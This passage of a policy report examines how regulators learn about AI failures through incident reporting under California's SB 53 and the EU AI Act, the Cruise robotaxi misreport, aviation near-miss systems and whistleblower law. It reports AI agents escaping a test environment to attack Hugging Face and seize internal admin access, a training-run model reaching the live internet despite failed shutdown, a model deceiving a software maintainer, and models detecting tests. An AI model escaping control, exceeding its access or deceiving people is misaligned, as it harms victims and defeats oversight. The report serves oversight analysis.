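| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers set by training), or alters or steals them | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
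| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | No harm, but the behaviour must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and must occur outside a test designed to provoke it |

A catastrophic risk must also involve particular conduct by the model. It might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or escape the control of its developer or user. Acting without meaningful human oversight, it might also carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

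These thresholds are very high. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in the world, the developer would not have to report the theft under SB 53 unless somebody was hurt as a result. The law's separate whistleblower provisions use a slightly broader definition, which includes thefts that lead to property damage. Only the fourth kind of incident requires no harm, so it is the only one that could cover a near miss.

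A developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both periods start at discovery, so a developer that monitors its models badly can report an incident later than one that monitors them well. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they identify incidents, but they write that framework themselves.

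According to the reporting section of the law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more may file an amended report but doesn't have to. The office must review developers' reports and may also review reports from the public. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a confidential online portal that both developers and the public can use.

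A large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A developer is large if its annual revenue is above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is always less than 0.2% of its revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but do not face this penalty.

The public will see very little of this. The law exempts the reports from public-records requests. State officials can pass them to legislators and the governor but, as CalMatters (2025) noted, may first redact what companies call trade secrets. The Office of Emergency Services must also produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined. The first is due on 1 January 2027, and California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*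 lists none filed so far. So few companies train models this large that even a vague description might identify one, and the office may publish little more than a total, which would have the same faults as the 24 and the 36.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The law had its first serious test in July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped the company's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Lecher (2026) reports in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* that about 700 agents took part without human direction.

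Although this sounds like exactly the kind of event the law was written for, the state said it fell below the reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Nobody died or was injured, and nothing suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion. OpenAI disclosed the attack itself, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

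OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor those models for serious incidents. Constantin quotes its proposed definition, which covers conduct that could bypass "a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This would have covered the Hugging Face incident, and compulsory monitoring would help developers notice such incidents. But the definition leaves out everything that happens inside the developer's own network. According to the state, OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's internal systems and gained administrator-level access to critical ones, which would not count as a serious incident under OpenAI's definition.

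The change to cover models in training may also matter less than it seems. Incident reports under SB 53 already include whether the incident involved internal use, so a developer can have a duty to report incidents involving a model it isn't selling. A model early in training may not yet have passed the computing threshold, and an amendment could cover such a model. For the Hugging Face attack, the main obstacle to a reporting duty seems to have been the amount of harm required.

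California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and issued a subpoena to OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. He sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair-competition and nuisance law instead of SB 53's penalty for unreported incidents. No court has ruled on his allegations yet.

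According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI said that it learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, days later, although there had been signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI could not get such a warning about events that had no outside victim.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported that the company had volunteered six further cases on 16 September and was introducing a new internal reporting process. With the Hugging Face attack and another event four days later, that makes eight. If the company and the attorney general were counting the same sort of thing, the public had heard about roughly one loss of control in ten. Many of the others may have been trivial, but outsiders can't check.

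The state's own investigators could not easily check either. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes the allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages about selected incidents. A subpoena is a much stronger tool than a reporting form, so if it produced so little, a "short and plain statement" would probably have produced less.

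No filing under SB 53's incident rules is publicly known for 2026, but this is weak evidence that there were none, since the law keeps filings confidential. No firm is known to have been penalized for failing to file. The most prominent accusation of a breach concerns another part of the law. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a complaint from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had released models without publishing risk assessments it had promised.

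In *Trust but Verify*, a report on how California should implement the law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that the state will need to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. A state that adopted California's thresholds would also have the Hugging Face gap.

### Two events that caused no known harm

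On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in a training run was supposed to search an offline copy of the web. Instead it got onto the live internet and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

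OpenAI probably did not have to report this incident in California. Nobody stole the weights, and there was no injury or large-scale damage. Only the fourth kind of reportable incident is arguable. The model got around one of its developer's controls, outside a test designed to make it do so. But the law also requires deception, and using a gap in a network restriction is not obviously deceptive. The developer would then have to judge whether the behaviour showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. In its safety case (its written argument that the run was safe), OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. A cautious lawyer might file a report on that basis, but another could reasonably decide that the law did not require one.

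OpenAI disclosed the event to the public within a week. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the pause lasted until 1 October. This was a much better response than in July, when OpenAI learned of the incident from the victim. But if faster detection now leads to more disclosures, the number of known incidents will rise for the same reason as in the invented example.

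The other event happened in July, when the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cyber safeguards. The model acted against a real software project and tried to mislead its maintainer. The institute published its findings in October 2026 in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and said that no harm had resulted. In an assessment the same month, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

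Anthropic almost certainly had no duty to report the incident under SB 53. The model had deceived an outsider, and the fourth kind of incident covers only deception "against the frontier developer", such as lying to the developer about its monitoring. If a model lies to an outsider while attacking their software, the developer has to report it only if someone gets hurt or the damage is enormous. The institute had no duty to report either, because the law places that duty on developers, but it could have used the portal as a member of the public.

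The public found out about the incident because the institute and the developer chose to publish. The institute's account is valuable partly because its staff also replayed the scenario. They found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. A reporting form would not have produced that finding, because it required an investigator with access to the model.

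Both events were near misses, and in both cases the developer's openness mattered more than the law. A supervisor cannot assume that other developers will be as open, or that these developers will stay open when an event is more embarrassing.

### Europe's wider definition

The EU's AI Act has separate reporting duties for high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring, and for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which include the most capable ones. It defines a serious incident much more broadly than California does. The term covers incidents that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

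| | California, frontier models | EU, models with systemic risk | EU, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developer | Provider of the model | Provider of the system |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | EU AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | National market surveillance authority |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk to life or of serious injury | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days | 2 to 15 days |
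| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Originally 2 August 2026; proposed delay to as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring |

The reporting deadlines for providers of general-purpose models come from the code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act itself sets no fixed number of days. A signatory has two days to make an initial report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five on a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, ten on a death, and fifteen on most other serious incidents. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that, whereas California requires no follow-up.

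The code also helps developers notice incidents. Signatories look for them in sources such as police reports, news coverage and research papers, and make it easier for the companies and people who use their models to report problems. A developer that relies only on its own monitoring can miss an incident for days, as OpenAI reportedly did with the Hugging Face attack.

The five-day category includes cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, even if no one is injured. The attack on Hugging Face seems to fit it well, but the EU's duties apply to providers that put models on the European market, and it is unclear whether they would cover an unreleased experimental model. The September event fits less well because there was no known breach of an outside system, and the British test apparently caused none of the harms in the Act. Europe's definition would cover more attacks but might still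 exclude both near misses. The code calls for relevant data on near misses only as part of a report on a serious incident.

For high-risk systems, the reporting deadlines are two days for incidents involving critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for other incidents. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If a firm that uses the system notices an incident first, it must tell the provider and the authorities. This matters for the lender with a rented model, because its supplier may never see the applicants the model wrongly refused.

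The fundamental-rights category could make unlawful discrimination by a credit model a reportable incident, even if nobody is physically harmed. But this broad definition doesn't help if a firm never checks its models for discrimination. American card lenders would have had little to report under such a rule, because the CFPB's examiners had to build alternative models to uncover the problem.

The reporting duty for high-risk systems has had little practical effect so far. The Commission's proposed delay would postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, leaving the duty with almost nothing to apply to. EU banks already report major technology incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. They normally send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. Supervisors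 therefore learn quickly about a failed payment system, but they are less likely to learn about a credit model that runs normally and produces wrong results.

### A report that misled

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

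Cruise noticed the crash, recognised that it had to report it, and filed a report the next day with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. But the report left out that the robotaxi had dragged the pedestrian. The other driver was at least partly responsible for everything before that point, so a reader would have concluded that the robotaxi had been unlucky. The dragging revealed a dangerous fault in how the software behaved after a collision.

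A law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before a meeting with California's Department of Motor Vehicles on the afternoon after the crash. Staff tried to inform the regulators by showing them the video, but had connection problems and did not describe the dragging aloud. The department later said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

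Cruise paid three penalties over its incomplete accounts. The California Public Utilities Commission approved a $112,500 payment in June 2024, NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty that September, and Cruise agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine in November. In the criminal case, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, under an agreement that let it avoid prosecution if it met certain conditions. The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company of its size. Losing the permits did far more damage to the business, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

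The Cruise case shows how a report in the form SB 53 requires could mislead. "A robotaxi struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path" is short, plain and true, but incomplete. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, and developers don't have to correct an initial report when they learn more. Regulators caught Cruise because a video existed and more than one agency was asking. An authority that receives a report on an AI agent should ask for logs of what the agent did, preferably complete ones, and check the firm's summary against them.

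### Near misses in aviation

In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system to warn TWA's.

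The United States responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots, controllers and others report dangerous situations confidentially. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, pays for the system, but the space agency NASA has run it since 1976. Pilots were reluctant to confess their mistakes to the FAA because it could suspend their licences, which NASA cannot do. NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details, look for patterns and warn airlines and regulators about hazards. They receive roughly 100,000 reports a year.

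Pilots also benefit from reporting, because the FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days and has no recent record of violations. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents, and airlines must still report accidents to investigators through a separate compulsory system. The near-miss reports are valuable for their detail about what nearly went wrong. Because they are voluntary, they cannot show how common a hazard is, and NASA warns users not to use them for that.

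AI lacks several of the conditions that make incident reporting work. California's reports go to an emergency agency, which can pass them to other state bodies, and the attorney general can sue the company that files them. OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control now appears in a lawsuit against it. The attorney general had good reason to use the admission, but lawyers at other developers will have noticed and may advise their companies to write down less.

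AI developers have no equivalent of the pilots' waiver either. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, but it doesn't reduce a developer's liability when it reports a near miss. A waiver for companies would also be harder to justify, because a company that tests a dangerous model in a weak environment may have chosen to save time or money, while a pilot who misreads a clearance has made a mistake in the moment. A sensible version could protect individual engineers from punishment for honest mistakes without excusing the company's decisions.

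Aviation also has ways to detect incidents that pilots don't report. Radar, for example, shows when two aircraft get too close. Outsiders can sometimes detect an AI agent when it attacks their computers, but usually only the developer can see what happens inside a training run. Airlines also fly the same types of aircraft into the same airports, so one airline's report is often useful to the others. AI developers use different models and keep their training methods secret, but the similar escapes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the summer of 2026 suggest that they could still learn a good deal from each other.

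Investigators can replay some AI near misses, as the British institute did, which nobody can do safely with a real aircraft. The institute may also be the closest equivalent to NASA that AI developers have, because it understands the models and cannot fine their makers. Engineers might therefore tell it things they would not tell a regulator.

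## Whistleblowers

Some employees do go to a regulator, and they may know what their employer has deliberately hidden. Suppose managers at the lender learn that examiners are coming and that nobody has read the credit model's monitoring reports for a year. They tell an analyst to write twelve sets of minutes for review meetings that never took place. The lender can then give any supervisor a file that looks complete. Examiners who recalculated the error rate would see that the model had got worse, but they might still believe that a committee had discussed it every month unless the analyst told them the minutes were false.

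Of the five channels, only whistleblowing can reveal deliberate concealment without the firm's cooperation. Examiners sometimes catch a firm hiding something, but they work from the records and staff the firm makes available, so they need luck or a hint about where to look. Outsiders can also expose a failure, as Hugging Face did when it told OpenAI about the attack, but only once the failure has reached them.

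### From a tip to a finding

An authority first checks whether the matter falls within its powers, then looks for something it can verify. An analyst's complaint that a lender doesn't take risk seriously gives the supervisor nothing to test. If the analyst instead reports that somebody created the minutes of a March meeting in November, and names the folder, an examiner can check the creation date in the computer system.

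The four grades of evidence apply here too. The analyst's word alone is a statement, though not one the firm has shaped. A copy of the manager's email asking for the minutes is better because it is an internal document. The most useful tip identifies a test that the supervisor's own staff can run. The analyst also may not need to risk legal trouble by copying files, because the supervisor can demand them once it knows they exist.

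The supervisor will usually need to ask whether the analyst wrote the minutes or only heard about them, who else was involved, and whether the minutes from earlier years are genuine. It cannot put these questions to the writer of an unsigned letter. A secure inbox solves much of this problem, because the analyst can reply without giving a name.

Checking the claim can still expose the source. If the supervisor asks the lender for the creation date of one file, the managers will guess who talked. The supervisor could instead ask for the dates of all committee papers, or send the same request to ten lenders. This takes longer, and may not help if only three people knew about the minutes. Many safety teams at AI developers are small, so the most specific evidence often carries the greatest risk for the person who gives it.

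### The EU's tool

In November 2025 the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, opened an online tool for whistleblowers. According to the European Commission, it is open to people with a professional connection to a provider of such models, or of other AI systems that the office supervises. They can write in any EU language, attach documents, stay anonymous and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) adds that contractors, shareholders and board members qualify as well as employees. Members of the public have a separate complaints tool, which requires them to identify themselves.

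The office has given itself seven working days to confirm receipt, fourteen to say whether it is competent to handle the case, and three months, or six in exceptional cases, to report on what it has done. According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), three dedicated staff members receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent before they share identifying information with third parties. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI insiders who want to raise concerns, called the framework promising but said that it could not verify the protections in practice. It had also given the office some advice on the policies, so it is not fully independent.

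For the first eight months, whistleblowers had to rely mainly on this confidentiality. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning that the law did not yet protect people who broke a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach of the AI Act. The EU's Whistleblower Directive already protected some whistleblowers because their reports also concerned product safety, privacy or another subject it covered.

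On 2 August 2026 the directive began to cover reports about the AI Act itself, so an employer may not retaliate against someone who makes one. According to AIWI, the person is protected even if mistaken, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and might show a violation. The AI Office also began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models that day, so it can now act on the reports it receives.

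The biggest weakness is that the directive protects only people whose contracts fall under EU law, while most of the leading Western developers do their research mainly in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool but has to rely on American law for protection if the employer finds out.

The Commission does not appear to have published how many reports it has received. Its notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the tool among its sources of information but gives no figures. A total would be a poor guide to how many violations occur, for the same reasons as with incident reports, but it would show whether insiders know about the tool and trust it. The share of reports that led the office to demand documents would be more informative.

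### Whom California protects

California's SB 53 protects all employees of frontier developers who report a violation of the law, such as a failure to report a critical safety incident or a false statement about catastrophic risk. It also protects "covered employees" who report a danger even if no law has been broken. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines covered employees as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

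It is unclear how many people SB 53's whistleblower protections cover. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a court could read the law's definition to include anyone who works on information security, or only the part of a safety team that handles catastrophic risk. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may not know whether they are protected until a judge decides.

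The danger must also be very large. A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, which, as for incident reports, means more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would seem not to count, whereas New York's existing law protects warnings about significant harm to even one person. Engineers can rarely estimate how many people a new kind of failure would kill, so a cautious engineer may stay silent.

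An OpenAI engineer could have told the attorney general about the attack on Hugging Face before the company disclosed it. The attack fell below the threshold for incident reports, so the company had no duty to report it. To claim whistleblower protection, the engineer could have argued that breaking into another company's computers violates other laws, which California's general whistleblower law covers. A covered employee could also have argued that agents outside the company's control posed a catastrophic danger. Both arguments are plausible, but someone risking a career would want more certainty.

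Protection also depends on whom the employee tells. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* lists the attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The list leaves out journalists and the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the incident reports. An employee who warns the office about a danger that breaks no law may therefore lack this protection.

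If a developer punishes an employee for making a report, the employee can sue. They first have to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same without the report. This helps employees, who seldom have access to the emails in which managers discussed them. The state's own penalty is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaches of the law's other main duties.

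Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The employee who reports gets monthly updates, and officers and directors see the reports every quarter, except any that accuse them. Internal reporting could get problems fixed faster than a state investigation would, and it makes it harder for a board to say later that it did not know about them.

California's SB 53 largely excludes contractors from its whistleblower protections, although developers often hire them to attack models in search of weaknesses. San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* reports that early drafts were broader and that legislators weakened the provisions before the governor signed them. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* suggests that a good lawyer could argue for including some contractors.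 The law also doesn't protect outside evaluators, who may see dangerous behaviour before most employees do.

Each year from January 2027, the state's attorney general must publish anonymised, combined information about covered employees' reports. This will be the first official indication of whether anyone uses these rights.

### The federal bill

The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill several of these gaps across the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced it in May 2025. It would protect contractors as well as employees who report breaches of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal AI technology, or failures to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger.

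| | EU directive, for AI Act reports | California's SB 53 | Proposed US act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees, contractors, suppliers and others with a work connection, under EU law | Employees, with more protection for those who manage the risk of critical incidents | Employees and contractors |
| What they can report | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of the law, and catastrophic dangers for covered employees | Breaches of federal law, security lapses and neglected dangers |
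| Status | Since 2 August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | In a Senate committee since May 2025 |

The bill has support outside Congress. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* mentions a letter from 22 groups to the chairman of the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, which has to consider the bill first. But Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, shows no step after the bill's referral to that committee and lists only one of the committee's 23 members as a cosponsor. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

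### What OpenAI's agreements did

Contracts can suppress reports that the law allows. According to the blog post *OpenAI exodus*, when the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, he gave up equity that made up 85% of his family's net worth to avoid signing a non-disparagement agreement, which would have barred him from criticising the company. Most people would not give up that much to be able to speak, and those who sign cannot easily warn others about what they signed.

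In July 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers who had already filed a formal complaint about OpenAI's agreements wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024) reports the letter's allegations that employees had to waive their federal rights, including the right to a reward for whistleblowing, and needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.

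A consent rule prevents anonymous reporting, since employees have to identify themselves to the company they want to report. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Grassley (2024) asked how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and how often OpenAI had granted it. Even a truthful answer of zero requests could have meant either that nobody had anything to report or that nobody dared to ask.

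Such clauses can deter whistleblowers even if no court would enforce them. Since 2011, an SEC rule has forbidden companies to impede people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency, including through confidentiality agreements. In 2023, the investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million to settle charges that its agreements violated the rule. But an employee reading a threatening contract without a lawyer is unlikely to know about the rule.

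OpenAI changed its practice under public pressure. In May 2024, before the letter to the SEC, Altman apologised for the clause on equity and said the company had never used it to take back vested shares. OpenAI then released most former employees from their non-disparagement terms and removed those terms from its standard exit papers. In October 2024 it published a policy on raising concerns, which allows staff to go to regulators. The SEC is not publicly known to have acted on the complaint. California made the most durable change with SB 53, which forbids frontier developers from making or enforcing contracts that prevent the disclosures the law protects. The ban does not cover public criticism, so a developer can still pay a departing researcher not to criticise it in the press.

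### A specific claim and a general warning

Kokotajlo and other insiders went public in June 2024 with a warning that OpenAI was racing recklessly. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo had made only one specific complaint, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this, but after The New York Times published the claim, the company told the newspaper that it had run small tests with an early form of the model, and that the safety board it shared with OpenAI had not reviewed them beforehand. The complaint was a small part of the warning, but it was the part someone could check, and it led to Microsoft's admission within days.

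The departures of autumn 2026 drew far more attention but produced less information that anyone could check. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two more senior colleagues publicly supported parts of what he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligent AI under control.

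But Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would lead to corner-cutting later. This would give a supervisor no event to investigate and no document to request. Hubinger's admission may be more useful, because he still worked at Anthropic and had reason to defend it. A supervisor could ask Anthropic what it would do if it built such a system before it had a plan.

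Coxon also said that models "know when they're being tested" and that this had become a daily part of working with them. A supervisor could check this by asking for the share of safety tests in which a model's reasoning mentions being tested, and for the results with and without those cases. If the model behaves much worse when it does not mention a test, the published safety results are probably too favourable.

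Anthropic did not dispute the warning directly. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman) reports that when CNN asked for comment, the company pointed to a follow-up post by Hubinger. He said in the post that Anthropic's own risk report acknowledged the concern but judged that present models posed little risk of gaining that kind of power. This is compatible with Coxon's warning, which was mainly about future models. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press.

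David Robinson was better placed to supply evidence. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures are growing as systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continued to improve its safety measures.

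Robinson's main example, the attack on Hugging Face, was already public. A broken culture is hard to verify, and a company can always answer that it is improving. But Robinson led the writing of 12 safety reports, and would probably know which tests the staff ran out of time for and whether anyone softened a finding between the first draft and the published version. A supervisor could compare the drafts with the final reports. The reported parts of the essay don't show that OpenAI misled anyone in its safety reports, but Robinson would be a good person to ask.

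Coxon and Robinson may have told an authority more in private, and the public would not know if they had. Their public warnings can still help a supervisor decide which company to examine first. It would be a mistake to treat the warnings as findings, or to dismiss them for lacking proof of wrongdoing, which neither man said he was offering.

### How much whistleblowers uncover

The best-known study of who exposes corporate fraud is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. They examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17% of detections, more than the media (13%), auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). Employees already knew where the problem was, so they did not need the auditors' and the SEC's legal powers to find it.

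Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. In American healthcare, employees who expose fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money it recovers. Employees brought 41% of the frauds in that industry to light, compared with 14% in other industries, though other differences between the industries may explain part of the gap. Of the employees whose names became known after they exposed fraud, 82% said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost much of their role.

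The study could include only discovered frauds, and the same economists later estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light. Employees could therefore be exposing 17% of known frauds but a much smaller share of all frauds. Fraud also usually breaks a clear law and leaves victims with losses, while a developer that skips a safety test may do neither.

The SEC pays whistleblowers for information, giving them 10% to 30% of the money collected in cases with penalties above $1 million. From the programme's start in 2011 to September 2024, it awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. Some of them lived abroad, which suggests that people will report to a foreign authority if they trust it. In the final year of that period, the SEC received about 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people.

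That year it paid awards to 47 people, about one for every 500 tips. Awards undercount the useful tips, because cases take years and many useful tips lead to penalties too small for an award. Still, an authority needs people to sort the tips. The EU's three staff members could manage a few detailed reports a month but would struggle with a large number of vague ones.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 hypothetical lenders falsify their monitoring records. Someone reports the falsification at a fifth of those 50, which gives ten true tips. Someone also reports falsification, by mistake or out of spite, at 1% of the 950 honest lenders, which gives nine or ten false tips. A tip therefore raises the chance that a lender is cheating from 5% to about 51%, which easily justifies an examination but not a penalty.

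A supervisor learns much less from the absence of a report than from a report. Of the roughly 980 lenders that nobody reported, 4% (40) are cheating. A supervisor who hears nothing about a lender therefore has almost as much reason to worry as before. The same applies to an AI developer whose employees have never contacted an authority.

Evidence about whistleblowing inside AI companies is thin. AIWI, a whistleblowing group, surveyed insiders at frontier developers in 2025 and concluded that they urgently needed a dedicated place to report concerns. Its announcement quotes two respondents, both in favour of such a channel, but gives no sample size or breakdown of the answers. People who answer a whistleblowing group's survey are probably more interested in whistleblowing than their colleagues. The survey is reasonable evidence that some insiders want a safe channel, but it can't show how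 many do, or how many have seen something they would report.

### What can distort a report

Employees see only part of a company. An engineer may know that a model failed a safety test in June but not that another team fixed the fault in July. An engineer may also see one lapse and take it for an exception when five other teams have had the same one. Once supervisors know that the test exists, they can correct for this by asking the firm for the whole record.

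Some whistleblowers have a grudge, often because the firm ignored them or passed them over for promotion. A grudge is a reason to check the claim more carefully, but it doesn't affect evidence such as the date of a computer file. Supervisors who reject reports from angry people would lose many good ones, because people who have tried and failed to fix a problem internally are likely to be angry.

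Employees of AI developers have unusually strong financial ties to their employers. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. He still held shares in OpenAI, which could give him a reason to criticise Anthropic, but he criticised OpenAI as well, at some risk to his own wealth. Most of his former colleagues have a financial reason not to criticise Anthropic. In September, the company was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and an employee with vested shares could lose a lot of money if a whistleblower's report delayed the sale. Neither the EU nor SB 53 offers whistleblowers a reward to offset that loss.

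Fear also keeps people quiet. According to Bot Mutiny, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets, and nothing public shows that the three were trying to report a danger. Their colleagues may still conclude that it is safer to say nothing, especially if they can't tell a leak from a protected report. Employees whose visas depend on their jobs have even more to lose.

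Finally, the authority may have no power to act on a true and well-documented report. Coxon's central complaint is that companies are racing to build systems they may not be able to control, but this conduct is mostly legal. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless a law has been broken, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. A fully protected engineer could therefore convince the attorney general that a model was dangerous, and the company could still continue training it.

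## How wrong firms' own accounts are, and which channels correct them

A supervisor with the power to act must still decide how far to believe what a firm reports. It helps to know how often such reports are wrong, which researchers can measure only by comparing them with an independent check. Such comparisons are rare for AI. Economists have made several for banks, and one of the most informative comparisons outside banking is of factories in India.

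### Thirty-two hiring audits, checked twice

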